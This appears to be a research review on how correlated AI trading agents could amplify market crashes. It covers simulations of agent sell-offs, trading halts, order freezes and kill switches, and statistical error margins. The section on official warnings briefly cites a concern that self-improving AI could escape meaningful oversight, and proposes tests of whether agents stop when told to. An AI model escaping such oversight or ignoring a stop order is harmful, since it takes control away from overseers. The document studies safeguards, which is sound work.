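The larger problem is that such checks would let most correlated selling through. A customer selling 300 shares they already own needs no credit, and the order has an ordinary price and size. Rule 15c3-5 targets orders that somebody cannot afford or did not intend, but ten thousand agents could sell together without placing any such order.

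### The case against halts

Supporters of halts argue that a pause gives traders time to check the news and gives buyers time to arrive. The five-second pause in May 2010 is their best example. Critics reply that traders who can see a halt coming have a reason to sell before it starts.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing (2024) worked out this argument mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, the more optimistic investors borrow from the more pessimistic ones to buy extra shares. The optimists adjust their holdings continuously as news arrives, but they can't do so during a halt. An investor who has borrowed three dollars for each dollar of their own would lose everything if the shares reopened a quarter lower. Optimists therefore won't hold shares bought with borrowed money through a halt, so the price when the halt begins has to be low enough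 for the pessimists to buy those shares.

Everyone expects this, so the price starts to reflect it well before the threshold. The breaker lowers the share price and raises its volatility, which makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. That likelihood rises further as the price gets closer, a pattern known as the magnet effect. The added volatility is greater when the pessimists own only a small share of the wealth, because the price in normal trading then mostly reflects the optimists' views and has further to fall.

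China's experience in January 2016 looks much like the model. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day after it fell 7 percent. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it did so again, reaching the 7 percent threshold within about two minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were unusually close together, so traders still holding shares after the pause had good reason to fear that the market would close before they could sell.

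Halts can also cause prices that traders normally keep in line to diverge. On 24 August 2015, the Limit Up-Limit Down rule triggered almost 1,300 trading pauses in 471 US shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, whose prices stay close to the value of their holdings only because traders can buy one and sell the other. Pauses in some of these securities made that trade difficult, and several large funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned.

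The evidence from the United States in 2020 is more favorable to halts. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts that March and concluded that they had calmed the market, without finding a clear magnet effect. However, the exchanges were reviewing their own rule, and four halts are a small sample. The theoretical model also leaves out panic, malfunctioning programs and temporary shortages of buyers, which are the usual reasons for halts. It shows that halts do some harm, but can't show whether the harm exceeds the benefit.

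### A simulated crash with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena measured the benefit in a market where the agents do make mistakes. They first recorded how three language models handle a single position, then filled a simulated market with agents that behaved the same way.

In the first stage, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each managed 300 shares in 108 situations, answering three times in each. The situations differed in the recent price change, from −6 to +6 percent, and in whether the position was losing money. In half of them, the model also read an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the report, and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. They nearly always sold the whole position.

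Without the report, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and did so in 89 percent of cases when the price had dropped 6 percent. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if its position was losing. In the worked model's terms, all three acted in a correlated way on the headline, but only DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, Gemini would add to φ, the share of each price move that triggers another.

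The simulated market runs for one hour in steps of one second, with a single asset worth $100 throughout. Value traders, who know this, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Suppose other traders sell at a steady rate of R shares a second. The price falls until the value traders buy as fast as the others sell, so

fall in dollars ≈ R ÷ 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which implies a fall of $2.50. The simulation gave $2.60. The 400 agents together own the same number of shares, but each agent decides once every four minutes, roughly the time one widely used agent design takes, and sells all its shares in one order. They can therefore sell up to 500 shares a second, which implies a fall of $6.25. The average fall was larger, at about 9.6 percent, because orders arrive in bursts and each sale moves the price up to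 five times as far when the market is volatile.

A crash in the paper means a fall to at least 5 percent below the asset's value. The false headline crashed the market in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used. Prices recovered within minutes, but the owners of 400 agents lost 5.2 percent of their holdings on average because the agents had sold near the bottom.

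The simulated market is thin, since selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent. A market five times as deep would need about 1,500 agents to make a crash certain, about 1 percent of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September. But those agents would all have to hold the same stock. If each of the 150,000 accounts held $30,000 of shares, as in the simulation, together they would own $4.5 billion, about as much as the mutual fund's program sold in May 2010. At that size, retail agents could threaten a small company's shares much more easily than the whole market.

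### Why the exchange pause missed the crash

Wang and Saxena then added Limit Up-Limit Down to the simulated market. It triggered no pauses in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, and 400 DeepSeek agents still pushed the price down 8.2 percent.

The rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold over about four minutes. If a price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80. The lower edge of the band is 5 percent below that, at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8 percent without reaching it. The same fall in ten seconds would have reached it.

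The simulated rule is simpler than the real one. Under the real rule, the reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent, so the band follows a falling price more slowly and might catch some of these crashes. But the real average is taken over trades rather than seconds, so a burst of selling at low prices would pull it down faster. The exact figure of 0 in 300 may not hold under the real rule, but the weakness is real, because a moving reference price is bad at detecting a fall that lasts about as long as its averaging period.

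The pause worked better against a faster shock. In another scenario, a program like the one in 2010 sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowered the price by 9.2 percent without any agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents selling as well, the fall reached 17.3 percent. Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall to 12.9 percent.

### Freezes, loss limits and stop-losses

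Controls on the agents themselves worked better than the exchange pause. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
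| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The order freeze is a simple rule that bypasses the language model. If the price falls in one minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation, the rule blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes. It works because it takes effect after the first few sales, while most agents are still generating their responses.

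The threshold is very low, however. The simulated price has random noise of one cent per second, which amounts to at most about 8 cents over a minute. The threshold is three times that, about 23 cents, so the freeze stops trading after a fall of about a quarter of a percent. One agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents even in a calm market. In an hour without any shock, the freeze falsely halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. It also blocks trades that would have steadied the price, since Gemini agents often buy after a fall.

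The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position, but the agent keeps its shares. A conventional stop-loss sells them. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past the 3 percent threshold, and those agents' sales pushed still more past it. The order freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. A kill switch for many agents should therefore stop them from trading without closing their positions. This is a drawback for the owner of any one agent, who may want to sell a falling share.

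Spreading the sales out lowers the rate of selling, but adding agents raises it again, so the measure helps less as the number of agents grows. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of headline runs and 600 agents crashed it in 97 percent. Splitting each sale into four parts prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

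Halts would be harder to justify if they trapped investors after bad news that was true. In one test, the asset's value fell by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value. With the freeze and the limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of that value.

Some of these results depend on small samples. The agents' behaviour in each situation comes from nine answers. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The headline results are steadier because two of the models sold every time. The researchers also had a live copy of Luna make each agent's decision after the headline, and 200 agents crashed the market in nine runs out of ten.

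The simulation can't test the magnet effect because its agents respond to the headline, the recent price change and their own losses, but not to the prospect of a freeze. Real agents could read the rules and sell as the price approached a threshold. The simulated freeze would be hard to anticipate because its threshold is so close to the current price. A looser threshold would cause fewer false alarms but give agents more room to sell before the freeze.

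### Selling rules in AI-run portfolios

Kohli simulated retail portfolios over years instead of a single share over an hour. Each client's agent runs on one of a few language models and invests in 20 large US companies, whose returns are drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. The agents can act alike because their models make similar predictions about which shares will do well, or because they have similar automatic selling rules.

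Half of the agents use a volatility target, which holds the full planned amount of shares in calm markets and less in turbulent ones:

share of planned holdings kept = target volatility ÷ estimated volatility, up to a maximum of 1

If a client's volatility target is 12 percent, the agent keeps all the holdings while estimated volatility is 12 percent or less. If the estimate rises to 16 percent, the agent keeps 12 ÷ 16, or three quarters, of them and sells the rest. Three in ten agents also use a drawdown rule, which halves a client's holdings after a loss of 15 percent.

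Kohli mainly measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, using the fall that is exceeded only 1 percent of the time. That fall was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. The next table shows how much various changes altered this measure with agents managing 5 percent of the market.

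| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
| Large random differences added to agents' views | +12% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on agents' combined trading when it surges | −35% |
| Varied settings in the selling rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

More providers made no difference because a view about one company mostly leads an agent to sell one share and buy another. When many agents do this together, they distort the prices of those two shares but hardly move the whole market, whereas the selling rules cut every holding at once. Kohli recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in individual shares, but ten equal providers changed the largest moves in single shares by only +1 to −3 percent, which is within the margin of error.

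This result follows partly from the design of the simulation, in which each client has a fixed target for the total amount held in shares and the language model's views only shift the portfolio slightly around it. The result would be very different if the language model persuaded every client to leave the stock market. Kohli came closest to testing this by feeding the agents false information. When the false information reached only one provider, prices fell 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of agents and 0.19 percent if it was one of ten equal-sized providers. When it reached every provider, the three successful measures together cut the fall from 1.22 to 0.64 percent.

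The best remedy also depends on the selling rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail selling by 65 percent and slower orders cut it by 19 percent. When every agent used the drawdown rule, slower orders cut it by 34 percent and varying the settings had no clear effect. Agents with volatility targets all respond to the same market volatility, and selling slowly doesn't change that signal. Drawdown rules produce sudden large sales, which do less damage if they are spread out.

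In replays of past crises, agents that managed 10 percent of the market deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points without the three measures and by 2.5 points with them. In the 2008 replay, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they had sold early and begun buying again before the market reached it. The measures had no detectable cost to clients.

Kohli had no data on real AI-run portfolios to check any of this against. The agents are formulas with correlations taken from studies of language models, and nobody knows how many real agents will use volatility targets or drawdown rules. The model also has no traders who buy expecting a recovery or sell ahead of the agents.

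### Do the simulations conflict?

The two papers appear to disagree about the effect of shared models. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a crash begins because every agent interprets a headline the same way, while in Kohli's, similar views hardly affect the market as a whole. Much of the difference comes from the assets available. Wang and Saxena's agents trade a single share, so an agent with a negative view of it can only sell for cash, while Kohli's agents can buy something else.

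The two simulations largely agree that, as in the worked model, adding more models helps only when some of them behave better. In the headline simulation, a mixture of all three models crashed the market in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents, the same as DeepSeek alone, because all three sell on bad news. In the larger sell-off, mixing reduced the fall from 17.3 percent to 12.8 percent because a third of the agents used Luna, which does not react to price falls.

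The papers disagree more sharply about selling after losses. In one, it halves the asset's value, and in the other, it adds a percentage point or two to a bad week's loss. The 3 percent trigger is much tighter than the 15 percent one, but the assumed effect of a sale on the price matters too. Kohli uses a square-root rule, under which a sale four times as large moves the price twice as far, so further selling in a wave has less and less effect. In the other paper's market, a sale four times as large moves the price at least four times as far. When Kohli instead assumed a proportional effect and gave every agent a selling rule, tail selling rose from 3.1 to 10.5 percent as the agents' share of the market grew from 5 to 20 percent.

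Data on large orders in ordinary trading support the square-root rule well. The rule is less certain to hold in a panic like that of May 2010, when buy orders nearly ran out. Kohli's results are therefore a better guide to losses over a bad week, while Wang and Saxena's are a better guide to a panic lasting about 15 minutes.

### The same controls on the day of a jobs report

An ordinary measurement error would move prices far too little to trigger an exchange halt. In the worked model, agents that take a shortfall of 100,000 jobs at face value push the price down by 1.00 percent. Feedback would have to multiply that fall by seven to reach the first market-wide threshold, which requires a φ of about 0.86. The breakers protect against the rare panic set off by a release, but not against the routine overreaction that makes up most of the amplification.

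By contrast, an order freeze with a threshold as sensitive as the simulated one would block agents after many jobs reports, including those where the price had moved by the right amount. In the studies of Treasury futures, a surprise of 75,000 jobs moved prices by roughly 0.3 percent in two minutes.

A freeze would also help less after a noisy statistic than after a false headline. It works in the simulation because the value traders know the asset is worth $100 and restore the price within minutes. After a jobs report, nobody knows the true figure until the revisions, and perhaps not even then. When the ten-minute freeze ends, the price is still wrong, and an agent that believes the number can place the same order it would have placed before. The pause is useful only if someone uses it to read the jobs report's notes on revisions and sampling error.

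Requiring a second source worked perfectly against the false headline but does nothing about measurement error. The models' own caution has the same limit. Given the false tweet of 2013 and a similar hoax, Luna chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions, mostly because the report needed confirmation. That reason doesn't apply to a payroll figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which needs no confirmation.

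Under Kohli's selling rules, a measurement error could also lower prices by a slower route. His agents estimate volatility by giving the latest day's squared return a weight of 6 percent and the previous estimate 94 percent. Suppose an agent is exactly at its target and a misread jobs report moves the market by twice its usual daily amount. The new variance is 0.94 + 0.06 × 4 = 1.18 times the old one, so estimated volatility rises by about 9 percent and the agent sells about 8 percent of its shares. The agent would sell even if the report had pushed prices up, because the formula ignores the direction of the move. Every agent with the same formula sells at the same time, although none has read the release. Varying the settings across agents would weaken this effect, however accurate the statistic is.

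None of these controls makes an agent give a noisy figure less weight. A position limit comes closest, because it caps how much an agent can bet on one figure. With a suitable limit, an agent that treats every figure as accurate would respond no more strongly to a surprise of 200,000 jobs than to one of 50,000. This is a crude version of the discount that bond traders applied to very disappointing figures in imprecise releases. The agent would still give small surprises too much weight, and neither simulation tested such a limit.

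### Official warnings and proposals

The most specific official statement on halting AI traders is *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility under stress. She raised two questions for research: whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would restrict or halt trading across a whole market if malfunctioning AI made prices collapse. A news report carried by Euronext went a little further and listed the guardrails among measures under consideration.

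Breeden also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, citing a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. She added that this could change quickly, and that having a person check everything agents do would probably be unrealistic. In her view, existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

A market-wide kill switch for AI traders would be harder to build than a circuit breaker. An exchange can measure a 7 percent fall, but to stop only the faulty models it would have to know which orders came from them. Regulated firms in Europe already report which algorithm was responsible for a trade, but only afterward, and not for agents that retail customers connect to their accounts. Stopping every AI agent would be simpler but would also remove those that buy when prices fall, like Gemini's in the simulation or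 the independent-minded agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment.

In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the Deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, called for tight training, monitoring and control of trading algorithms that choose their own strategies, and for building regulators' rules into them. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. The committee was more worried by November, when the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. The report's summary treats this mainly as a cyber and operational risk, and does not propose a trading halt.

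According to the same summary, hedge funds with borrowed money pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets, and their sales contributed to a rise in French yields. These funds respond to losses and lenders' demands much as Kohli's agents respond to their selling rules, so limits on synchronized selling would be useful even if AI agents never became important in bond markets.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote about controlling AI in an article on 30 September. His subject was broader than the trading halt that the headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, might suggest. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, quotes him on models that improve themselves and could escape meaningful oversight. He proposed "rigorous model testing" before and after release to make sure that people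 can intervene, and thought formal regulation was not the right place to start. According to Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, he also wanted testing to establish confidence in the safeguards meant to contain these systems. Such tests could check whether an agent stops trading when told to, though the passages quoted in these reports don't mention trading.

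The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical third parties by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Those rules let regulators oversee the shared suppliers that the financial system depends on. In Kohli's simulation, such oversight would matter most when one large provider fails or is fed false data.

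In the United States, the main initiative is the June letter from House Democrats to the SEC, which does not appear to have answered publicly. The SEC can already examine brokers' controls over customers' agents under Rule 15c3-5, but the rule's limits apply to each broker separately, and no broker can see whether its customers' agents are selling at the same time as agents at other brokers. Kohli suggests that platforms could combine their totals in encrypted form, so that a regulator would learn how much all the agents were selling without seeing any client's trades.

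Banks may not be ready even for controls on their own systems. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

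## Proposals for more accurate statistics and clearer error margins

Trading halts and order limits take effect after agents have misread a figure. Statistical agencies could act earlier, either by publishing a more accurate figure or by making its likely error easier to use. In the worked model, a better survey reduces var(ε), the variance of the measurement error, while a clearer error margin moves the agents' weight on the release towards the correct weight, k*. The evidence here concerns noisy statistics and the people who read them, so we can infer little from it about correlated agents.

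### Larger samples and more replies

Sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of employers that respond, so halving the standard error requires four times as many. The table applies this to the worked model, where the true surprise has a standard deviation of 60,000 jobs. The last column gives the total price variance when every agent treats the figure as exact, divided by the variance when every agent weights it correctly.

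| Payroll sample | Standard error | Correct weight | Price variance at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present size | 75,000 | 0.39 | 4.1 times |
| Response rate raised from 43 to 60 percent | 63,500 | 0.47 | 3.2 times |
| Twice as large | 53,000 | 0.56 | 2.6 times |
| Four times as large | 37,500 | 0.72 | 1.8 times |

Even if the sample were four times as large, a market of agents that take the figure at face value would still have almost twice the justified variance. If half the agents learned to weight the current figure correctly, the variance would fall to 2.1 times the justified level, which is lower than doubling the sample would achieve. However, a better survey also helps people who never look at error margins.

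The gains in the table are optimistic, because a larger sample does not reduce errors in seasonal adjustment or in the allowance for firms opening and closing. There is also little time to collect replies. Manning and Mance report in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) staff generally have 9 to 16 days to collect them from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies before starting on the first estimate. With a fourfold sample, they would have to reach almost half a million in the same period.

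Funding is the other obstacle. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested about $648 million for the BLS, roughly 8 percent less than the year before. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are undermining the bureau's ability to supply reliable data. In 2025 the BLS stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked resources, which slightly increased the sampling error in the inflation figures.

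The BLS and the Census Bureau have been modernizing the household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, since 2023. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), response rates have fallen steadily, labor and travel cost more, and interviewers have to make more contacts to reach the same sample size. The project's stated aim is to keep the survey sustainable, so its success might only stop the error from growing. It would not change the payroll figure.

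Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced about £10 million of extra spending on core economic statistics in June 2025, after an outside review criticised how the office was run. The ONS also planned to replace the Labour Force Survey, whose response rate had collapsed, with a mainly online survey in November 2026 at the earliest.

### Tax records and private payroll data

Tax records cover nearly every US employer, but Manning and Mance write that the records take seven to nine months to reach the list from which the BLS draws its sample. A new firm takes at least a year to start contributing data.

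Until then the BLS relies on its modelled allowance for firms opening and closing. It changed the model with the January 2026 figures to use information from the current month's sample, according to *January 2026 Jobs Report*. When surveyed employers start cutting jobs, the allowance for new firms should now shrink at once instead of following past patterns. If the change works, it will reduce the runs of errors in one direction around turning points, which agents with a fixed coefficient handle worst. But a sampling error can now enter the estimate twice, directly and through the model.

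Private companies have faster data. A large payroll processor knows within days how many people its customers paid. An amendment to the European Union's statistics law, in force since the end of 2024, allows Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and national agencies to request data that private companies hold. The usual objection to using payroll data is that a processor's customers are not a random sample of employers, and they change whenever the processor wins or loses a contract. Fast administrative data also need revising, as happened in 2025 with Britain's monthly count of employees from tax records.

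These sources also make the remaining error harder to quantify. Statisticians have a formula for the standard error of a random sample, but not for that of a list of customers. *Measuring and Communicating the Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* singles out administrative and "big data" sets as cases where some kinds of uncertainty are hard to measure. Replacing survey answers with payroll records could therefore make the figure more accurate but leave agents less able to judge how much weight to give it.

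### Publishing later or less often

In August 2025 President Trump nominated the economist E.J. Antoni to head the BLS. Fortune (2025) reported that a week earlier Antoni had told Fox News Digital that the bureau should suspend the monthly jobs report until it was "corrected" and keep publishing the slower quarterly data. Econbrowser's *Trump’s pick for BLS commissioner suggests suspending the monthly jobs report* took the quarterly data to mean the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a count from tax records that comes out about five months after each quarter ends.

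Supporters of suspending the monthly jobs report argued that accuracy matters more than frequency, while critics argued that a pause would reduce transparency and unsettle markets, according to NewsNation's *BLS nominee EJ Antoni floats suspending monthly jobs report*. The proposal faded quickly. The economist Stephen Moore said Antoni had backed off the idea (RNZ, 2025), and the White House press secretary said continuing the monthly report was "the plan", according to the journalist Dan Burns. The White House withdrew Antoni's nomination at the end of September.

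In the worked model, suspending the preliminary release removes the amplification completely, because agents have no measurement error to trade on and the price moves only when the true figure appears. Suspension would also cost almost nothing. But agents would probably trade on private estimates instead, which might be less accurate. If every agent took a private figure with a standard error of 120,000 jobs at face value, the price variance would be nine times the correct level, compared with 4.1 times with the official figure.

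The government shutdown of autumn 2025 briefly tested employment estimates from private companies, though one month is too little to judge them by. With no official report for October, the payroll processor ADP estimated that private employers had added 42,000 jobs, and the data company Revelio Labs estimated that total employment had fallen by about 9,000. The BLS later reported that private employers had added 52,000 jobs but total employment had fallen by 105,000. ADP's figure was close for the part of the economy it covers, but a trader who relied on either company would have missed most of the fall in total employment.

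Private figures might do less harm if agents did not all use the same one. Suppose three companies each publish an estimate with a standard error of 120,000, their errors are independent, and a third of the agents follow each. The average of the three errors then has a standard deviation of about 69,000, slightly less than the official figure's. Using different data sources can cancel errors that would remain if different models all read the same number. However, traders would more likely settle on the best-known estimate, and companies that draw on the same job advertisements would share some errors.

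A milder proposal is to wait for more replies. Manning and Mance explain that the BLS keeps collecting for six weeks after the first deadline, partly because some employers' pay periods have not ended by then. In 2022–2024 the average revision between the first and third estimates was 42,000 jobs, which implies a standard deviation of about 53,000 if revisions are normally distributed. If this error adds to a sampling error of 74,000, publishing only the third estimate would remove about a third of the error variance but delay publication by two months. A federal directive also requires agencies to keep the interval before publication "as short as practicable".

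Even a short delay can help when the problem is a processing mistake. In August 2025 the ONS held back its July retail sales figures for two weeks to check them, and found errors in its seasonal adjustment.

An agency could also keep its monthly release but lead with a comparison of longer periods. For 2013, Statistics Canada put the standard error of the change in employment at 28,900 from one month to the next, 22,100 between the last three months and the three before, and 8,000 between twelve-month periods. The objection is that traders want the newest information and would subtract last month's average from this month's to recover it.

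### Whether more precision always helps

When agents take the release at face value, making it more precise always reduces the amplification. The theoretical dispute is about Morris and Shin's rational traders, who want to match one another and may neglect useful private information when the public figure becomes more precise.

Under Svensson's one-eighth limit, making a payroll release with a standard error of 75,000 jobs more precise does harm only if each trader has a private estimate of payroll growth with an error below about 27,000 jobs. It is hard to believe that traders have such accurate estimates when the official survey covers 119,000 businesses and agencies, so this possible harm gives little reason to oppose a larger sample.

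The case for publishing nothing is somewhat stronger. If traders put a weight of 0.9 on matching others and 0.1 on the truth, the threshold in Morris, Shin and Tong's reply implies that withholding the release is better when private estimates have errors below about 67,000. Some companies' estimates might be that accurate. But the theory also requires traders' errors to be independent. If AI agents all took their estimates from one payroll processor or one language model, they would have little private information, and suspending the official report would only replace one shared error with another.

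### Stating the margin

Most agencies publish a single number for each statistic. Manski (2015), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, argues that this may lead readers to treat the number as free of error or to misjudge the size of the error. He distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, while permanent uncertainty remains, for example because some people never answer a survey. Conceptual uncertainty concerns what the figure means, and arises, for example, when choosing how to adjust for seasonal changes. He later called the habit of ignoring these uncertainties "incredible certitude".

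A writer in Significance, a statistics magazine, wants agencies to measure errors and report them more prominently, in news releases as well as technical documents. The BLS did this once, in the 2015 headline that gave April's job gain as a range. Printing a margin takes very little work once an agency has calculated it, but only sampling error has a standard formula. A margin that covers sampling error alone can make a figure look more precise than it is.

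The agencies have mainly feared that readers would misunderstand the margin or lose trust in the figures. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested both possibilities on more than 7,000 British adults, some in November 2018 and the rest in August 2020. Everyone read a short ONS statement giving the latest annual GDP growth, which was 1.5 percent in the first round and −21.7 percent in the second. A control group saw only that number. Other groups also saw the word "about", a sentence on revisions, a 60 percent interval, a shaded strip or a bell curve.

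To judge the answers, Galvão and Mitchell assumed a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, based on twenty years of revisions. This implied a 30 percent chance that growth in 2018 was really between 1.2 and 1.8 percent. Only about 10 percent of the control group chose the correct answer from the seven options, fewer than if they had guessed at random. The interval and the bell curve raised the share by 3 to 7 percentage points, but more than four in five people still chose a wrong answer.

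The control group knew that the figure was uncertain but judged the amount of uncertainty inconsistently. On average, they put the chance that growth was exactly the published number at 50 percent, when the chance that it would round to that number was about 5 percent. Yet in 2020 the range of true values that would not have surprised them averaged 12.6 points, far wider than the 95 percent interval of about 3 points. Numerical margins narrowed that range sharply. A margin can therefore correct readers who distrust a figure too much as well as those who trust it too much, although the pandemic may have justified more doubt than a standard error from calmer years implies.

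Error margins did not make people more likely to blame revisions on mistakes or vested interests. They helped most among people who had heard of the ONS, trusted it and knew what GDP was. Purely verbal warnings worsened the probability estimates of people who were neither informed nor trusting.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a numerical range and 3.51 with a sentence warning that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The small drop with the range was not statistically significant in that experiment, but it was when the researchers pooled four experiments.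 Trust in the source hardly changed when they expressed the uncertainty in numbers.

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of an article on the labor market saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, and others saw an estimated 3.9 percent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

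For trading, a margin is meant to reduce trust in the number somewhat, since a reader who had taken the payroll figure at face value should trust it less after learning its standard error. The second experiment's result is more troubling. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was did not change significantly, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Readers who notice only that a margin exists would discount precise and imprecise releases equally.

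### Margins that software can read

Some agencies already publish error measures as data. The Census Bureau's *Economic Indicators* describes a database that programs can query directly, and its sample query for housing construction includes a field called "error_data" along with the published value. The catalogue in the bureau's *Time Series Economic Indicators Time Series* lists the advance reports on retail sales and durable goods, which move markets, in the same database. But the bureau's introduction does not define the field, so a programmer would have to check what it holds for each series.

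The Census Bureau's annual household survey has a clearer format. The code for an estimate ends in E and the code for its margin of error ends in M, according to *Notes on ACS Data*. For monthly employment, Statistics Canada's *Labour force characteristics by province, age group and sex, seasonally adjusted* also printed standard errors beside its estimates for September 2018. IRIU's data catalogue entry for a now inactive table, *Labour force characteristics, monthly, seasonally adjusted, inactive*, lists the standard error of the monthly change among its data.

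The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains its payroll margin in a technical note, which is easier for a language model to use than for a rule-based program. For the household survey, it also publishes tables that give 90 percent ranges and mark whether each change is statistically significant. A program could easily use that mark but would probably use it badly. An agent that ignored every statistically insignificant change would react too little. In the worked model, for example, a surprise of −96,000 should still get a weight of 0.39, even though it is smaller than the margin of about 122,000.

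Statistical offices have made less progress on error margins for GDP. Galvão and Mitchell quote the ONS as saying that it, like the other national statistical offices of the G7, published no sampling or other error for GDP. In April 2020 the ONS proposed drawing 68 percent intervals around its estimates, based on past revisions. The Bank of England has long published its own range for past growth, with a standard deviation that has varied between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points. Eurostat has a research project on the subject called Comunikos.

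Adding a margin to a data feed would cost little, but the benefit might also be small. The payroll sampling margin barely changes from month to month, so a programmer could already build it into a fixed coefficient. An agent would learn more from figures that vary, such as the share of employers who replied in time or the expected size of the next revision, which Hautsch and Hess were able to forecast from past revisions. The fastest programs might not use these figures either, so a margin in the feed is more likely to influence agents that hold positions for weeks.

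### A test on language models

The experiments on margins used people, and language models may respond differently. They can apply the formula for the correct weight if asked, but an agent that has to trade on a long document may never think of doing so. The British design could extend the simple test outlined earlier, which compares two standard errors, by also varying where and how the margin appears. Each model would receive the same jobs report in several versions:

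- the headline figure and the forecast alone
- the same, with a sentence warning that the figure may be revised
- the same, with a standard error of 30,000 or 120,000 beside the headline
- the same, with that standard error in a technical note at the end
- the same, with that standard error in a separate data field

The reports would come from an invented country, since a model may have learned the usual margin of error for US payrolls. Every version would state how much true surprises normally vary. The researchers would regress each model's orders on the published surprise and scale the slope so that 1 means trading as if the published surprise were exact. The scaled slope is the weight the model gives the release.

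The correct slopes are 0.8 for the smaller standard error and 0.2 for the larger. If the slope stayed near 1 in every version, printing margins would not help, and regulators would need better data or limits on positions. If it fell by the same amount for both standard errors, the models would be responding to the presence of a warning rather than its size, as readers did in the 2020 experiment. If it fell only when the margin was printed beside the headline, agencies would have a reason to move it there, which would be an easy change.

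The test would not need many reports. If surprises have a standard deviation of 96,000 jobs and a model's orders vary by the equivalent of 50,000 jobs for other reasons, a hundred invented reports per version would measure each slope with a standard error of about 0.05. Running the test on a dozen models from different companies would also show whether an error margin makes their orders less alike. The margin might not have that effect, because models that all discount a figure correctly still trade in the same direction, though in smaller amounts.
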